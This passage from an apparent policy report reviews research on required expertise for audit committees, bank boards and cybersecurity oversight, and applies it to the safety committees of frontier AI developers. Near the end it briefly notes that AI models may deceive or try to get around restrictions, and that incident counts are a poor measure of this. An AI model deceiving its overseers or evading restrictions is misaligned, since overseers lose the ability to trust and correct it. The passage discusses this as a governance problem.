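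Kim and colleagues also treat the rule on experts as compulsory, but a company could leave its committee unchanged and explain why. Companies that did so are not among the 26, so the study describes only companies that responded by adding an expert. The study counts anyone who has been a chief executive or chairman as an expert, so some of the 26 may have added no accounting knowledge. At least four of the 26 also had to enlarge their committees and remove members who were not independent, so it is harder to attribute any improvement to the expert.

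### Other reforms in the same years

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act changed much more than audit committees. It created a regulator for auditors, limited the consulting work that auditors could sell to their clients, and made chief executives and chief financial officers certify the accounts. It also required managers to report on their internal controls and, at many companies, made the outside auditor check those controls.

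Kim and colleagues argue that these reforms cancel out in the comparison because they applied to every company. They do so only if they affected companies with and without an expert equally. An audit of internal controls probably helps most where controls are weak, and the companies without an expert had restated their accounts more often to begin with. The average audit fee at the 26 companies rose from about $1.1 million to $2.8 million, and fees rose at least as steeply at the matched companies. Kim and colleagues attribute the general rise mainly to the new requirements on internal controls. Those requirements evidently changed audits far more than the rule on experts did, so even a small difference in their effect on the two groups could distort the result.

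Total numbers of restatements cannot separate these causes. Cunningham (2025) told Congress in *Reassessing Sarbanes-Oxley* that restatements peaked at 1,788 in 2006 and had fallen to 479 by 2024, despite rising by more than a quarter since 2020. He argues that their persistence suggests the Act did little to reduce errors. But stricter checks can uncover more old errors before they prevent new ones, which could explain the early peak. The later decline is also hard to interpret, because the number of public companies fell from about 6,500 to about 4,000 after the Act. Cunningham mainly criticizes the audits of internal controls, and he accepts that some of the improvement others credit to them may have come from stronger audit committees or from executives certifying the accounts.

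The scandals that led to the Act, such as Enron, also gave directors and auditors reason to be more careful, whatever Congress did. Szerwo concludes that researchers cannot fully separate the response to the law from the response to the scandals. He also cites research by Linck, Netter and Yang, who found that the Act raised directors' pay, workload and legal risk and substantially changed who served on boards. An expert appointed in 2004 may therefore have differed from one appointed in 2000 for reasons unrelated to the rule on expertise.

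An earlier reform offers a cleaner test, although it concerned independence and committee size. In December 1999 the SEC approved stock exchange rules that required audit committees to have at least three members, all independent. The test is cleaner because the rules dealt only with audit committees, did not respond to misconduct at any particular company and came well before the Enron scandal (Kim and Klein, 2017). *Did the 1999 NYSE and NASDAQ Listing Standard Changes on Audit Committee* studied 1,122 companies and found no gain in market value or in the quality of financial reporting at those that had to change their committees. Investors did not welcome the rules even at companies with a record of poor reporting, which should have had the most to gain.

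About 2% of the companies, including Apple and Costco, used an exception to keep a member who was not independent. They defended the choice by citing experience and expertise. Kim and Klein repeated their analysis without these companies and got the same results. Their study gives reason for caution about the evidence on experts. Several earlier studies had also associated independent audit committees with less fraud and fewer restatements, but the expected benefit did not appear when a rule imposed independence on the remaining companies.

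Research on banks is more favorable to expertise mandates. Mitch Daniels School of Management's *Why Financial Expertise on Audit Committees Matters for Banks* (2026) describes a difference-in-differences study by Diana Choi, who used a 1991 banking law and the 1999 exchange rules, both of which, according to the summary, required more financial expertise on audit committees. Choi examined how soon banks record expected loan losses. Managers have some freedom to delay this, which temporarily raises reported profits. Banks subject to the mandates began recording losses sooner and restated their accounts less often. The improvement was greater at banks with high-quality auditors and effective boards.

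This is the most direct evidence that required expertise can improve reporting, but it has limits. The summary gives no effect sizes. The 1999 rules are a weak test because the New York Stock Exchange let each board decide what expertise meant. The 1991 law also changed much else in bank regulation. Szerwo's results suggest further caution about banks. In his data, former audit partners who had joined their first audit committee before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act were associated with fewer restatements in most industries. Among financial companies and utilities, they were associated only with fewer internal-control weaknesses.

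### When outside directors can learn about a company

In *When are outside directors effective?* (2010), Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas studied companies that had to add outside directors under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act and related exchange rules. They found no average effect on performance, but performance improved where outsiders could easily learn about the company and worsened where this was difficult.

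In an earlier draft, Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas (2007) treated information about a company as easy to get if many financial analysts followed it, agreed about its coming profits and made accurate forecasts. They predicted how much each board would change based on whether its audit committee already met the new standard of independence in 2000. By 2005, boards whose committees had not met it had raised their share of outside directors by about 11 percentage points more than other boards had.

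The last step was to compare this predicted change with the change in each company's performance. Companies may add outsiders because they are doing badly, which would make the outsiders look harmful, and using the predicted change avoids this problem. The method assumes that failing to meet the standard in 2000 affected later performance only through the board. As with the studies of experts, this assumption would be wrong if other parts of the Act affected these companies differently from those that had met the standard.

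In the draft, raising the share of outside directors by ten percentage points increased return on assets (profit as a share of what the company owns) by about 2.9 percentage points where information was easy to obtain, and reduced it by about 3.9 points where information was hard to obtain. The average board had ten members, so a ten-point increase roughly amounts to replacing one insider with an outsider. The estimated effect on share returns over five years was a gain of 88% where information was easy to obtain and a loss of 69% where it was hard. It is hard to believe that one director could matter so much, so the direction of these results is more credible than their size.

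Duchin and colleagues studied independence, but their result supports the case for technical knowledge on boards. An outside director who cannot find out what is happening may block good decisions or approve bad ones. Technical knowledge could make finding out easier, because a director who understands the subject needs less explanation and knows what to ask for. However, the study does not test this, and some information is hard for anyone outside the company to get. A frontier AI developer may keep its most important test results private, and even a director with technical expertise needs access to them. Analysts' profit forecasts are also a poor measure of how hard it is to learn about a model's dangers.

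### Complying without changing much

Kim and colleagues studied a small number of companies partly because of how they define an expert. If any former chief executive counts as a financial expert, most large companies already had one when the Act passed. Some investors and accountants have objected to such a broad definition. When the SEC asked in 2015 whether it should change the qualifications for audit committees, Dennis Beresford, a former chairman of the body that sets American accounting standards, urged it to reconsider the rule that lets people qualify as experts by supervising others. He thought too many people held the title without the necessary knowledge of accounting and auditing.

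A stricter definition might make little difference. Szerwo found that in 83% of the 24,163 company-years he examined between 2006 and 2014, the audit committee already had at least one accounting expert. Most companies had more expertise than the rule required, at least on paper. He suggests that the newer experts may have been less useful because suitable people were scarce or because companies complied "in form but not in spirit".

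This is worth taking seriously because the gap between former audit partners recruited before and after the Act is large. Szerwo estimates that adding one of the earlier recruits to a committee of four was associated with a fall in the yearly risk of a serious restatement from 2.1% to 1.2%, and in that of an internal-control weakness from 2.4% to 1.4%. He found no such association for the later recruits.

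Szerwo also tried to predict which companies would appoint a former audit partner, using features of the company and its board. His predictions were less accurate after the Act than before it. Companies may have appointed these partners because they needed them before the Act, and because other companies were doing so after it. But the benefits of having a former partner could also have become more widely known.

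In *CEO power and the strategic selection of accounting financial experts*, Bedford (2023) found that companies with powerful chief executives were less likely to appoint accounting experts, especially those with experience, high status and no social ties to the chief executive. Without such experts, powerful chief executives were more likely to use their discretion over the accounts to meet or narrowly beat analysts' profit forecasts. Bedford found no sign that experts were turning these companies down. This is a serious weakness in any rule that lets a company define and choose its own expert, because the companies that most need one may also be the best at avoiding one.

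A company can also avoid accountants out of snobbery. Erkens and Bonner (2013), in *The Role of Firm Status in Appointments of Accounting Financial Experts*, studied large, medium-sized and small American companies in the S&P 1500 index between 1999 and 2008. Many were reluctant to appoint accounting experts despite pressure from regulators, which left them more prone to financial reporting problems. Erkens and Bonner proposed status as an explanation. Computerwoche's *A 'Status Gap' That Weakens Audit Committees* reports their finding that high-status directors at prominent companies made audit committees worse. A company that wants an impressive board may pass over accountants, the people best able to check its accounts, even if nobody there wants weak oversight.

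The European Union's 2014 audit directive requires competence, whereas the American rule requires only disclosure. At least one member of the audit committee must be competent in accounting or auditing, and the committee as a whole must have competence relevant to the company's sector. The directive lets different members supply the accounting and industry knowledge, which reduces the recruiting problem that worried the SEC, since a company does not need to find one independent person who has both. But "competence" can be interpreted as loosely as "expertise", and requiring sector competence only of the committee as a whole makes it easy for each member to assume that someone else understands the subject.

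The American results cannot show whether the European version works better, because the American rule has a different standard and a different penalty for ignoring it. The evidence that the American rule reduced misreporting is itself weak, since the most direct study relies on 26 companies and its main result depends on how the researchers chose the comparison. Choi's research on banks makes it plausible that required expertise can help where regulators and auditors are already pressing for accurate accounts. All this evidence concerns financial expertise on audit committees, and under Sarbanes-Oxley the company decided who qualified. None of these studies tests a rule that makes every member pass an examination or lets a regulator reject an unqualified director.

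## Experiments, tests and interviews with directors

An examination for directors would improve oversight only if those who passed were better at judging managers than those who failed. Experiments come closest to testing this, because people with different knowledge assess the same accounts or dispute. Tests and interviews add evidence on how much directors know and how they use that knowledge in real committees.

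### What experts notice

McDaniel, Martin and Maines (2002), in *Evaluating financial reporting quality*, compared how financial experts and people who were merely financially literate assessed the quality of a company's financial reporting, overall and item by item. The experts were 20 managers from audit firms and the others were 18 graduates of executive MBA programs, according to a review by DeZoort, Hermanson and colleagues (2002), *Audit Committee Effectiveness*.

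The literate participants were more likely to raise concerns about one-time events or subjects that the business press covers, while the experts were more likely to question less prominent items that recur every year. When a company writes off a failed acquisition, for instance, a literate director might concentrate on the write-off and an expert on the yearly estimate of how many customers will never pay. The experts' overall verdicts were also more consistent with their ratings of qualities, such as relevance, that American accounting standards use to define good reporting.

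This suggests that a safety committee of literate directors could miss problems in the routine parts of a report. They would probably ask whether a model could help someone build a weapon, but might overlook a small change in how staff score the tests. However, the experiment shows only that the two groups worried about different things, not that the experts were right more often. The literate participants also raised some concerns that the experts were less likely to mention, so a committee of only experts might miss problems too.

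McDaniel and colleagues expect that adding an expert would change what a committee discusses. This is plausible, but they base it on the answers of individuals who were not directors. DeZoort and colleagues complained in 2002 that researchers had hardly studied how audit committee members work as a group.

Their review also describes a 1998 experiment by DeZoort in which 87 serving audit committee members evaluated a company's internal controls. Members with experience in auditing and evaluating controls gave answers closer to those of professional auditors. They were also more consistent, agreed more with one another and better understood what drove their own judgments. If the auditors' answers were good, experience improved the members' judgment.

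### Whose side directors take

A director who notices a problem may still side with the managers who caused it. In *The effects of corporate governance experience and financial-reporting and audit knowledge*, DeZoort and Salterio (2001) gave 68 Canadian audit committee members a case in which an auditor and a company's managers disagreed about an accounting policy. The auditor argued for "substance over form", the principle that accounts should show what a deal really does, whatever its legal wording. For example, a company should not record a sale if a side letter leaves the customer free to return the goods. The members also took tests of their knowledge and problem-solving ability.

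Members who knew more about auditing supported the auditor more, as did those with more experience as independent directors. Members who were also senior managers at the time supported management more. Knowledge of financial accounting and problem-solving ability made no significant difference.

These results count against testing directors only on the subject they oversee. Members who knew how auditors check accounts were more willing to back the auditor, while knowing how to read accounts made no detectable difference. If AI is similar, a safety committee may gain more from understanding how evaluators test a model than from understanding how engineers build one. The evidence is modest, because a study of 68 people could easily miss a small effect of accounting knowledge, and directors who already sympathized with auditors may have made more effort to learn about auditing.

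Directors who support the auditor are also not necessarily right. *Experience, Episodic Knowledge and Judgment in an Audit Committee Member Task* (Singtokul, 2010) reviews a 2003 experiment in which DeZoort and others asked audit committee members about a correction that an auditor had proposed. Members who had worked in public accounting were less likely than the others to recommend it. Their written explanations suggest that they thought the amount was too small to matter, and they may have been correct.

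DeZoort and his co-authors published a repeat of this experiment in 2008, after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act had taken effect. Support for the auditor was higher, and the increase came from members with public accounting experience. Singtokul thinks these members felt more responsible for settling the question and had become more cautious. The Act may not have caused the increase, since much else had changed between the two experiments, including the reputation of accountants after Enron. But people with the same qualification behaved quite differently in different circumstances, which suggests that expertise alone does not determine how strict a director will be.

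Singtokul then tested whether people can acquire this kind of judgment through practice. Students played a game in which one person, as a manager, reported results and another, as an auditor, decided whether to accept them. Singtokul varied how much a manager lost if the auditor caught an aggressive report. These students and a control group that had not played the game then acted as audit committee members settling a dispute between an auditor and a manager.

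Students who had played the auditor supported the auditor more than the control group did, especially if they had been diligent. Students who had played an aggressive manager also supported the auditor more, perhaps because they had learned how managers exaggerate. Playing a conservative manager had no significant effect. Singtokul chose who played which role, so the game probably caused the difference between the former auditors and the control group. But the students partly chose how diligent or aggressive to be, and the same traits may have influenced their later decisions.

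The result for aggressive managers seems to conflict with DeZoort and Salterio's finding that directors who were also senior managers sided with management. This may be because those directors still held management jobs, while the students had finished playing managers and had no loyalty to the role. If so, a former employee of an AI developer could be a useful sceptic on its board, but a current executive at another company might sympathize with the developer's managers.

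### How much directors know

The best-known test of directors' financial knowledge is a quiz by Katherine Schipper and Roman Weil, two accounting professors at the University of Chicago. Weil and two colleagues gave it to 1,466 people at executive education sessions between 2002 and 2005. Nearly all were directors, top executives or company lawyers, and about a fifth served on audit committees. *Revisiting Financial (Accounting) Literacy* (Giacomino, Wall and Akers, 2009) reports that the average score was 32%, or eight of the 25 questions.

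Thirteen of the questions covered material from a first-year MBA accounting course, and participants averaged 42% on them. Only 39% knew that retained earnings are part of the owners' claim on a company's assets. One of the wrong answers described them as cash available for dividends. On the 12 questions about advanced accounting and the work of audit committees, the average was 21%. It was 12% on materiality, which concerns how large an error must be to matter, and 5% on how managers manipulate profits. Weil and his colleagues concluded that the participants were not yet financially literate, and added that the directors who volunteered for the quiz were probably more confident than those who declined.

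The scoring makes these results look worse than they are. Twelve questions had more than one correct answer, and participants got credit for them only if they judged every choice correctly. A director with an 80% chance of being right about each of four choices would have only a 41% chance (0.8⁴) of getting the whole question right. When the researchers scored each choice separately, the median score was 58%. Guessing at random would give about 50%, so the strict scoring only partly explains the low results.

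Giacomino and colleagues gave the same quiz to 49 undergraduates studying accounting or finance. The best 30 averaged 29%, slightly less than the directors, although graduates of their accounting program had one of the best records in the country on the accountants' licensing exam. Either the students knew surprisingly little or the quiz is a poor measure of basic knowledge. Schipper and Weil themselves warned that a director with a low score might work on more specialized subjects.

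The result also depends on what "literacy" means. The stock exchanges' advisers meant the ability to read and understand basic financial statements. Weil's definition also requires understanding the judgments behind the numbers and how managers could use them to mislead. That is closer to working technical knowledge, so many of the directors who failed his test might still have had technical literacy.

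Other tests gave different results. *Testing the Financial Literacy and Expertise of Audit Committee Members* (Giacomino, Akers and Wall, 2009) compared the Chicago quiz with one from an association of finance executives and one from the accounting firm Deloitte. Only three topics appeared in all three quizzes. Members of the executives' association who reported their scores on its quiz averaged 67%, and undergraduates averaged 68%. Agreeing on the content of a licensing exam for AI directors would be even harder, because AI safety lacks the agreed body of rules that accounting has had for decades.

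None of the three quizzes measured decisions, so a director's score may not show whether they challenge managers or ask good questions.

Coates, Marais and Weil (2007), in *Audit Committee Financial Literacy*, scored the audit committees of about 300 large companies to see whether knowledge was linked to results. Scores did not change between 1996 and 2000 but rose significantly by 2004. Companies whose scores rose had share returns 4.6% a year higher than the others, after adjustment. The scores measured a committee's potential to be financially literate, not its members' answers to a test. Well-run companies may also have improved their committees sooner, so the higher returns are weak evidence that literacy made companies more valuable.

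### Whether training helps

Low scores are a reason to train directors, but they don't show that training works. The directors who took the Chicago quiz were attending educational sessions, and the median score stayed at eight for several years. That doesn't show how much they learned, because each session had new participants. A fair test would randomly assign some directors to a course, then give both groups a report with a hidden flaw and count how many in each group found it.

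Singtokul's experiment is the closest of these studies to such a test, since it changed people's experience and then measured their decisions. It suggests that courses should combine lectures with practice at checking someone else's claims. For a safety committee, this could mean letting directors try to make a dangerous model look safe in a mock evaluation. But Singtokul studied students shortly after a game, and measured support for the auditor rather than accuracy. The experiment doesn't show whether a director would remember the lesson a year later, in front of a chief executive.

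Companies seem to have done little to find out what their directors know. According to Giacomino and colleagues, none of the 27 audit committee chairs surveyed by Schipper and Weil reported a formal process for assessing or improving members' financial literacy. The survey was small and predates 2009. *The Governance Committee Process for U.S. Publicly Traded Firms*, which reports interviews about the committees that nominate directors, suggests that one obstacle is that some boards' cultures do not support formal requirements for director education.

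Self-testing avoids this resistance. Australia's financial regulator, ASIC, offers directors a free, confidential ten-question test, the *Financial reporting quiz for directors*. Directors can find gaps in their knowledge without embarrassment, but shareholders and regulators don't learn who has them. Some financial and cybersecurity laws go further and require companies to train their directors, though attending a course doesn't prove that a director learned anything.

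### What happens in committees

Audit committees have more expertise than they once did, and people who deal with them mostly think they have improved. For *Corporate Governance in the Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Era*, Cohen, Krishnamoorthy and Wright (2010) interviewed 30 managers and partners at three of the four largest audit firms, repeating a study they had done shortly before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The auditors described committees as more active, diligent, expert and powerful. The business publication CFO reported that auditors met committees two or three times a year in 2000 and more than six times a year by 2006, when the new interviews took place.

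Directors gave a similar account. For *The effectiveness of SOX regulation*, Cohen, Hayes and colleagues interviewed 22 experienced American directors, who thought audit committees had become better monitors and credited the Act's requirements on financial expertise and internal controls. The auditors' agreement makes the directors' account more believable. Neither group could separate the effect of expertise from that of more meetings and greater fear of scandal.

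The improvement did not extend to disputes with managers. The auditors told Cohen, Krishnamoorthy and Wright that committees were often passive in these disputes, and that auditors and managers tried to settle disagreements before the committee heard of them. About half said discussions with the committee did not help to resolve disputes. Many also said management was still a key influence on hiring and dismissing auditors, although the Act gives that power to the committee.

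This limits what we can learn from the experiments on disputes. DeZoort and Salterio presented directors with both sides of a disagreement. In practice, a director who would have backed the auditor may never learn that there was a disagreement. A safety committee could have the same problem if the staff who test a model settle their objections with the managers who want to release it. More knowledge might help directors suspect that something was missing, but a rule requiring staff to report disagreements would be more reliable.

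The American Accounting Association's *Summary of Paper* describes later interviews with 21 partners at the four largest audit firms, who averaged almost 27 years of experience. They considered audit committees more technically capable than in earlier eras, but still thought that managers often had the most influence over the auditor's job and that contentious accounting questions were usually settled before reaching the committee.

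Cybersecurity had become a major subject, but audit committees often lacked expertise in it and relied on their auditors to educate them. In Deloitte's *Audit Committee Practices Report 2025* (2025), 62% of audit committees had primary responsibility for overseeing cybersecurity risk. A committee that learns a subject from the people whose work it oversees will find it hard to notice what they have left out.

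Beasley and co-authors interviewed 42 audit committee members at American public companies for *The Audit Committee Oversight Process* (2009) to learn how much of the committees' work was substantive and how much was ceremonial, done mainly because outsiders expect to see it. Many members tried to monitor financial reporting properly and avoided joining committees that existed for show. Yet the researchers found both kinds of work in all six areas they examined. Answers differed notably depending on whether members had accounting expertise and whether they had joined before or after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act.

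Directors with more expertise do not always apply more scrutiny. *How U.S. audit committees oversee internal control over financial reporting* reports a survey in which experience in internal auditing was associated with more oversight of internal controls, but an accounting licence with less. The researchers call this analysis exploratory. Licensed accountants may need less time to review the controls, or they may trust the auditors too readily. If the pattern is real, it fits the earlier evidence that experience with the particular checks a committee oversees is more useful than a general qualification in the field.

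### Directors who understand AI

Research on audit committees gives reason to doubt directors' own assessments of how much they know about AI. DeZoort and colleagues describe two surveys from 1992 in which 50 outside auditors and 61 heads of internal audit rated audit committee members' expertise. Both groups gave significantly lower ratings than 52 committee members gave themselves. The auditors may have been too harsh, but people who know little about a subject are also poorly placed to judge how much they don't know. Still, in a 1991 survey of 40 audit committee chairs at large American banks, about half acknowledged that their committees lacked members with expertise in the areas they oversaw.

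Recruiters' figures are based on the jobs directors have held, not on self-assessment. Corporate Board Member's *Boards May Need To 'Build' Their Own AI-Literate Candidates* cites the 2026 edition of an annual report by Heidrick & Struggles, an executive search firm. Of the directors who joined Fortune 500 boards in 2025, 19% had worked in the technology sector, and only 6% had been a chief technology, information or data officer. The firm concludes that a large group of experienced directors who understand AI "has not yet fully emerged".

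These figures are a poor measure of knowledge. A former head of marketing at a software company would count among the 19%, while a professor of machine learning might not. The figures also depend on what companies wanted in a director, as well as who was available. Search firms are paid to find people who are hard to find, so they have an interest in emphasizing scarcity. Bloomberg Law reported that the National Association of Corporate Directors, which offers training to directors, has urged boards to be "aggressive" in reviewing their membership as technology changes. That may be good advice, but it isn't evidence of how much directors know.

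Corporate Board Member describes a shortage of directors who have helped a major institution adopt AI successfully. That experience is useful to a bank or a retailer, but it need not include judging whether a model is dangerous. One remedy the article suggests is teaching AI to a company's own executives, which would not help fill an independent safety committee. Another is having outside specialists train several existing directors, which could make the whole committee AI-literate.

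Finding enough experts is a less discouraging prospect than the Fortune 500 figures suggest. Only six companies signed the Accord, so putting one expert on each of their safety committees would take six people. The difficulty is finding six who are also independent and willing to serve.

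## Expert directors in banking, cybersecurity and technology

AI safety has no settled standards like those in accounting, so banking and cybersecurity are closer comparisons. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bought complicated securities with a short track record. In cybersecurity, companies must keep changing their defences because hackers keep changing their attacks.

### Expert directors and bank losses

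*Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance* (Minton, Taillard and Williamson, 2014) found that American banks with more financial experts among their independent directors took more risk before the financial crisis and did worse during it. Many critics later blamed bank directors for not understanding finance, but these data suggest that directors' expertise may have contributed to the risk-taking.

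An earlier draft, *Do Independence and Financial Expertise of the Board Matter for Risk Taking* (2010), covers up to 322 banks, savings institutions and investment banks a year between 2003 and 2008. It counts directors as experts if they had worked in a financial institution, held a finance job elsewhere, invested professionally or taught a subject such as finance or economics. Even by this broad definition, experts made up only 22% of independent directors in 2003 and 27% in 2008, and more than a fifth of the institutions had none. Only 12% of the experts were commercial bankers.

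Share prices fell 40% on average over 2007 and 2008. They fell about 5% further where the proportion of experts was one standard deviation higher (roughly the typical gap between an institution and the average). When Minton and colleagues also adjusted for lending against property and sources of funding, the link disappeared in the full sample but remained among the larger half of institutions. Large banks with more experts entered the crisis with less capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors and other lenders do. Before the crisis, their shares were more volatile, and they earned more in 2006. However, these banks had not lent more against property, so the experts do not seem to have steered them into the housing market in particular.

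German evidence points the other way. Hau and Thum (2009), in *Subprime Crisis and Board (In-)Competence*, studied the 29 largest German banks, where a supervisory board of non-executives oversees the managers. They scored 593 board members on 14 yes-or-no questions about education, finance experience and management experience, then compared each board's average score with losses between early 2007 and September 2008 at the 25 banks with usable figures. Banks whose boards were one standard deviation above the average in finance experience lost 46% less relative to their assets by Hau and Thum's calculation, or about 37% less with an exact conversion from logarithms. Education and management experience made no significant difference.

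State-owned banks lost about three times as much as private ones, allowing for size. Among the board members who represented the owners, 37% at private banks had worked in a bank, compared with 14% at state-owned banks, where politicians and civil servants held many seats. Hau and Thum argue that incompetent boards caused the losses, and not the reverse, because a chief executive cannot choose whether the state owns the bank or how many politicians it appoints. But state ownership may have led to losses in other ways, and they cite observers who thought these banks had no viable business and took risks to make up for it. They suspect that weak boards caused these problems too, but a sample of 25 banks is too small to separate the explanations.

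The American and German findings can both be true because financial knowledge helps directors pursue whatever goal they have. Suppose a bank funds $100 billion of assets with $95 billion of deposits and $5 billion of shareholders' money. A safe strategy would earn $1 billion. A risky strategy has an even chance of gaining $8 billion or losing $10 billion, so on average it loses $1 billion. A director who does not understand the risky strategy might approve it by mistake.

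A director who fully understands the risky strategy might approve it too, because shareholders cannot lose more than they have invested. Their stake would be worth $6 billion under the safe strategy. Under the risky one, it would be worth either $13 billion or nothing, an average of $6.5 billion. If the bet fails, shareholders lose $5 billion, and depositors or the government that insures them lose another $5 billion. An expert who puts shareholders first therefore has a reason to choose the risky strategy, even though it is worse for everyone taken together.

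German directors may therefore have approved risks they did not understand. In a 2011 summary of their work, Minton and colleagues suggest that American experts may have understood the risks and accepted them on the shareholders' behalf. They also suggest that familiarity with complex securities may have made experts more willing to use them. They tested neither idea, though they found no sign that powerful chief executives had picked experts to rubber-stamp their plans. Banks that already wanted more risk may also have recruited more financial experts.

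The studies could also be reconciled if a little expertise prevents mistakes but a lot causes overconfidence. Board members of state-owned German banks had very little, meeting on average 0.39 of the six criteria for finance experience. But Minton and colleagues got similar results when they compared institutions that had at least one expert with those that had none, which counts against this explanation.

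Shareholders' interests cannot fully explain why banks with more financial experts on their boards take more risk. Froneberg, Kiesel and Schiereck (2015), in *Impact of Supervisory Board Members' Professional Background on Banks' Risk-Taking*, studied 200 regional cooperative banks in Germany between 2004 and 2009. Banks with more financial expertise on their boards took more risk and performed no better. Cooperative banks mostly belong to their own customers, who have equal votes however much they invest, so pressure from profit-seeking investors should be weaker there. Froneberg and colleagues attribute these results to overconfident entrepreneurs on the boards.

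Where directors gained their experience may also matter. Fernandes and Fich measured how long directors had worked in banking, and Minton and colleagues acknowledge that the results were very different from their own. According to *Is Insufficient Supervisory Board Competence a Risk Factor for Banks?* (Hau, Radach and Thum, 2024), Fernandes and Fich linked financial experience inside the bank to more capital and fewer government rescues, but found no clear effect of experience gained elsewhere. An AI expert may likewise need time at a developer before being much use there, which is an argument for long terms of office.

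Hau and colleagues reviewed studies from more than a dozen countries and concluded that the great majority link competent boards to better performance. Their review omits the study by Minton and colleagues. Most of the studies it includes measure performance by profit relative to assets or to shareholders' money, and a bank can raise both ratios for years by taking risks that have not yet caused losses. In *Financial Experts on the Board*, Apergis (2019) linked financial experts to both better performance and higher risk at the same British banks, especially the large ones.

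A frontier AI developer resembles the bank in the example, because a serious accident could cost outsiders far more than shareholders have invested. An expert on its safety committee might recognize that a release is dangerous and still support it, if the committee's goal is to maximize the company's value. The bank studies suggest that a rule requiring expertise should also state clearly whom the experts should protect.

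### How supervisors vet bank directors

Under the Sarbanes-Oxley rule, a company decides for itself whether a director is an expert, whereas banks in the euro area have to convince a supervisor. The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the largest of them, sets out its criteria in the *Guide to fit and proper assessments* (2021). They are the candidate's experience, reputation, conflicts of interest and available time, and the board's collective suitability, meaning whether its members together know enough to run or oversee the bank. A board can therefore include someone with no background in finance if other members have one.

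Germany has tried this kind of test since 2009, when it required supervisory boards as a whole to have the knowledge, skills and experience to oversee their banks. The financial regulator, BaFin, must approve new members. Hau and colleagues repeated their scoring for 2023 at the 17 banks that remained from the original sample. Scores had risen only slightly at most banks, and state-owned banks were still far behind. Part of the rise in education scores probably came from the general increase in university degrees. BaFin had rejected very few candidates since 2010.

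If there were few rejections because banks had stopped proposing weak candidates, the scores should have risen more. Hau and colleagues blame the vague standard, which requires members to understand the company's business and be able to assess its risks. They doubt that this gives BaFin any real power to turn someone down. Biographical scores omit anything directors learned through training, so boards may have improved more than the scores suggest. Even so, the German experience suggests that a licensing power achieves little if the regulator cannot say exactly what a candidate lacks.

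Supervisors can also approve experts in the wrong subject. Hau and colleagues quote the journalist Dirk Schütz on the board of Credit Suisse, the Swiss bank that nearly collapsed in 2023. Its appointments in 2015 included the head of a pharmaceutical company and Sebastian Thrun, a pioneer of self-driving cars. Schütz complained that the board had little banking expertise and that the Swiss regulator had readily approved every appointment. One case is weak evidence that the board's makeup caused the bank's troubles, but it shows how an impressive technical reputation can hide a lack of relevant knowledge. An AI developer could make the same mistake by appointing a famous engineer who has never evaluated a model for dangerous abilities.

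The ECB has since made its expectations about technology more specific. In 2023, 13% of the large banks it supervises still reported having no board member with IT expertise, according to the ECB's *IT and cyber risk* (2023). The ECB's *New policy for more bank board expertise on ICT and security risks* (2024) describes a policy that took effect in March 2024. Under this policy, every board member must have a sufficient understanding of technology and security risks. At least one non-executive should also have recent expertise, for which the ECB considers five years of practical experience adequate. The ECB recommends training for all members at least once a year.

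This design reduces the risk that the other members will defer to the specialist, since they must understand the basics too. The ECB applies the policy case by case, allowing for a bank's size and exposure, so a bank can still argue that it doesn't need a specialist.

American law is looser. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires large bank holding companies to have a board risk committee with at least one risk management expert. RMA, a trade association for risk managers, points out that the Act gives no specific criteria for such an expert, whereas the Sarbanes-Oxley rules define a financial expert (RMA, 2020).

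### Whether technology experts prevent cyberattacks

The ECB's *Annual report on the outcome of the SREP IT Risk Questionnaire* summarizes what more than 100 supervised banks reported about their technology for 2018. Banks with at least three IT experts on their boards gave their own risks and controls worse ratings than other banks gave theirs. Yet banks with more experts reported fewer successful cyberattacks and less unplanned downtime of critical systems. They spent more on new technology and monitored its risks more closely. FinTech Futures' *Banks with IT-savvy board are hit less by cyberattacks and downtime* adds that only banks with two or fewer experts reported between 50 and 90 successful attacks, the highest range in the data.

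The harsher self-ratings fit the idea that knowledgeable directors notice more problems. The ECB thought banks in general rated themselves too optimistically, so the lower ratings may have been more accurate.

Counts of reported cyberattacks are a poor measure of security because a company can report only the attacks it notices. Suppose one bank suffers 40 successful attacks in a year and detects 20 of them, while another suffers 25 and detects 24. The second bank is safer but reports more attacks. If directors with technology expertise insist on better monitoring, their companies will look less secure than they are when compared with companies that detect fewer of their attacks.

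The bias makes the ECB's result more encouraging, since banks with more experts reported fewer attacks despite closer monitoring. Downtime is a better measure than reported attacks, because a bank can hardly overlook the failure of its payment system. But the report gives only simple correlations, based on banks' own descriptions of their boards and systems. Banks with complex systems also reported more successful attacks, and complexity may affect both who joins the board and how easily hackers get in. If most banks had two or fewer experts, the worst-hit banks would probably be among them by chance alone.

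Trends over time are just as hard to interpret. Banks reported 27 cyber incidents to the ECB in 2017, when it introduced its reporting process, and 100 in 2020. Some of that rise may have come from banks learning to report incidents. The number had fallen to 78 by 2022, although the ECB noted that cybersecurity agencies described an increasingly hostile environment.

AI developers will have the same problem. A company that watches its models closely will record more deception and more attempts to get around restrictions than one that rarely looks. Judging safety committees by the number of recorded incidents would therefore reward those that investigate least. Outsiders could compare companies more fairly by running the same tests on every company's models, or by counting only incidents that a company could not have missed.

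### Why the SEC dropped its rule on cyber experts

In 2022 the SEC proposed that public companies disclose which of their directors, if any, had cybersecurity expertise. The proposal did not define expertise, but it listed evidence such as past jobs and professional certificates. Under the proposal, being named as an expert would not have exposed a director to extra liability. The SEC dropped this requirement in 2023 when it adopted its other rules on cybersecurity disclosure.

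Supporters told the SEC that investors needed information about directors' cybersecurity expertise to judge companies and to vote on directors. According to the SEC (2023), many opponents replied that cybersecurity was like any other risk, which directors could oversee with general skills. They expected the proposed rule to push companies into recruiting specialists who were already scarce. Some predicted less diverse boards, or less money for cyber defences. Others feared that hackers and foreign governments would target anyone a company named as its expert.

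The SEC was persuaded that managers do most of the work of designing and running cybersecurity, and that directors with broad skills "often effectively oversee" it without specific expertise. It added that information about directors' expertise might not matter to investors in every company, and that a company that thought it needed an expert on its board would probably say so anyway. Inside Cybersecurity reported that the National Association of Corporate Directors had considered the proposal "regulatory overreach" and welcomed the decision to emphasize managers' expertise.

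The first argument would also apply to financial experts, since managers run a company's accounting too, yet the SEC has required companies to disclose those experts since 2003. The main difference is that Congress ordered the earlier rule. The SEC's explanation also cites no evidence on how well generalist directors oversee cybersecurity, and the CLS Blue Sky Blog interviews suggest that these directors often struggle.

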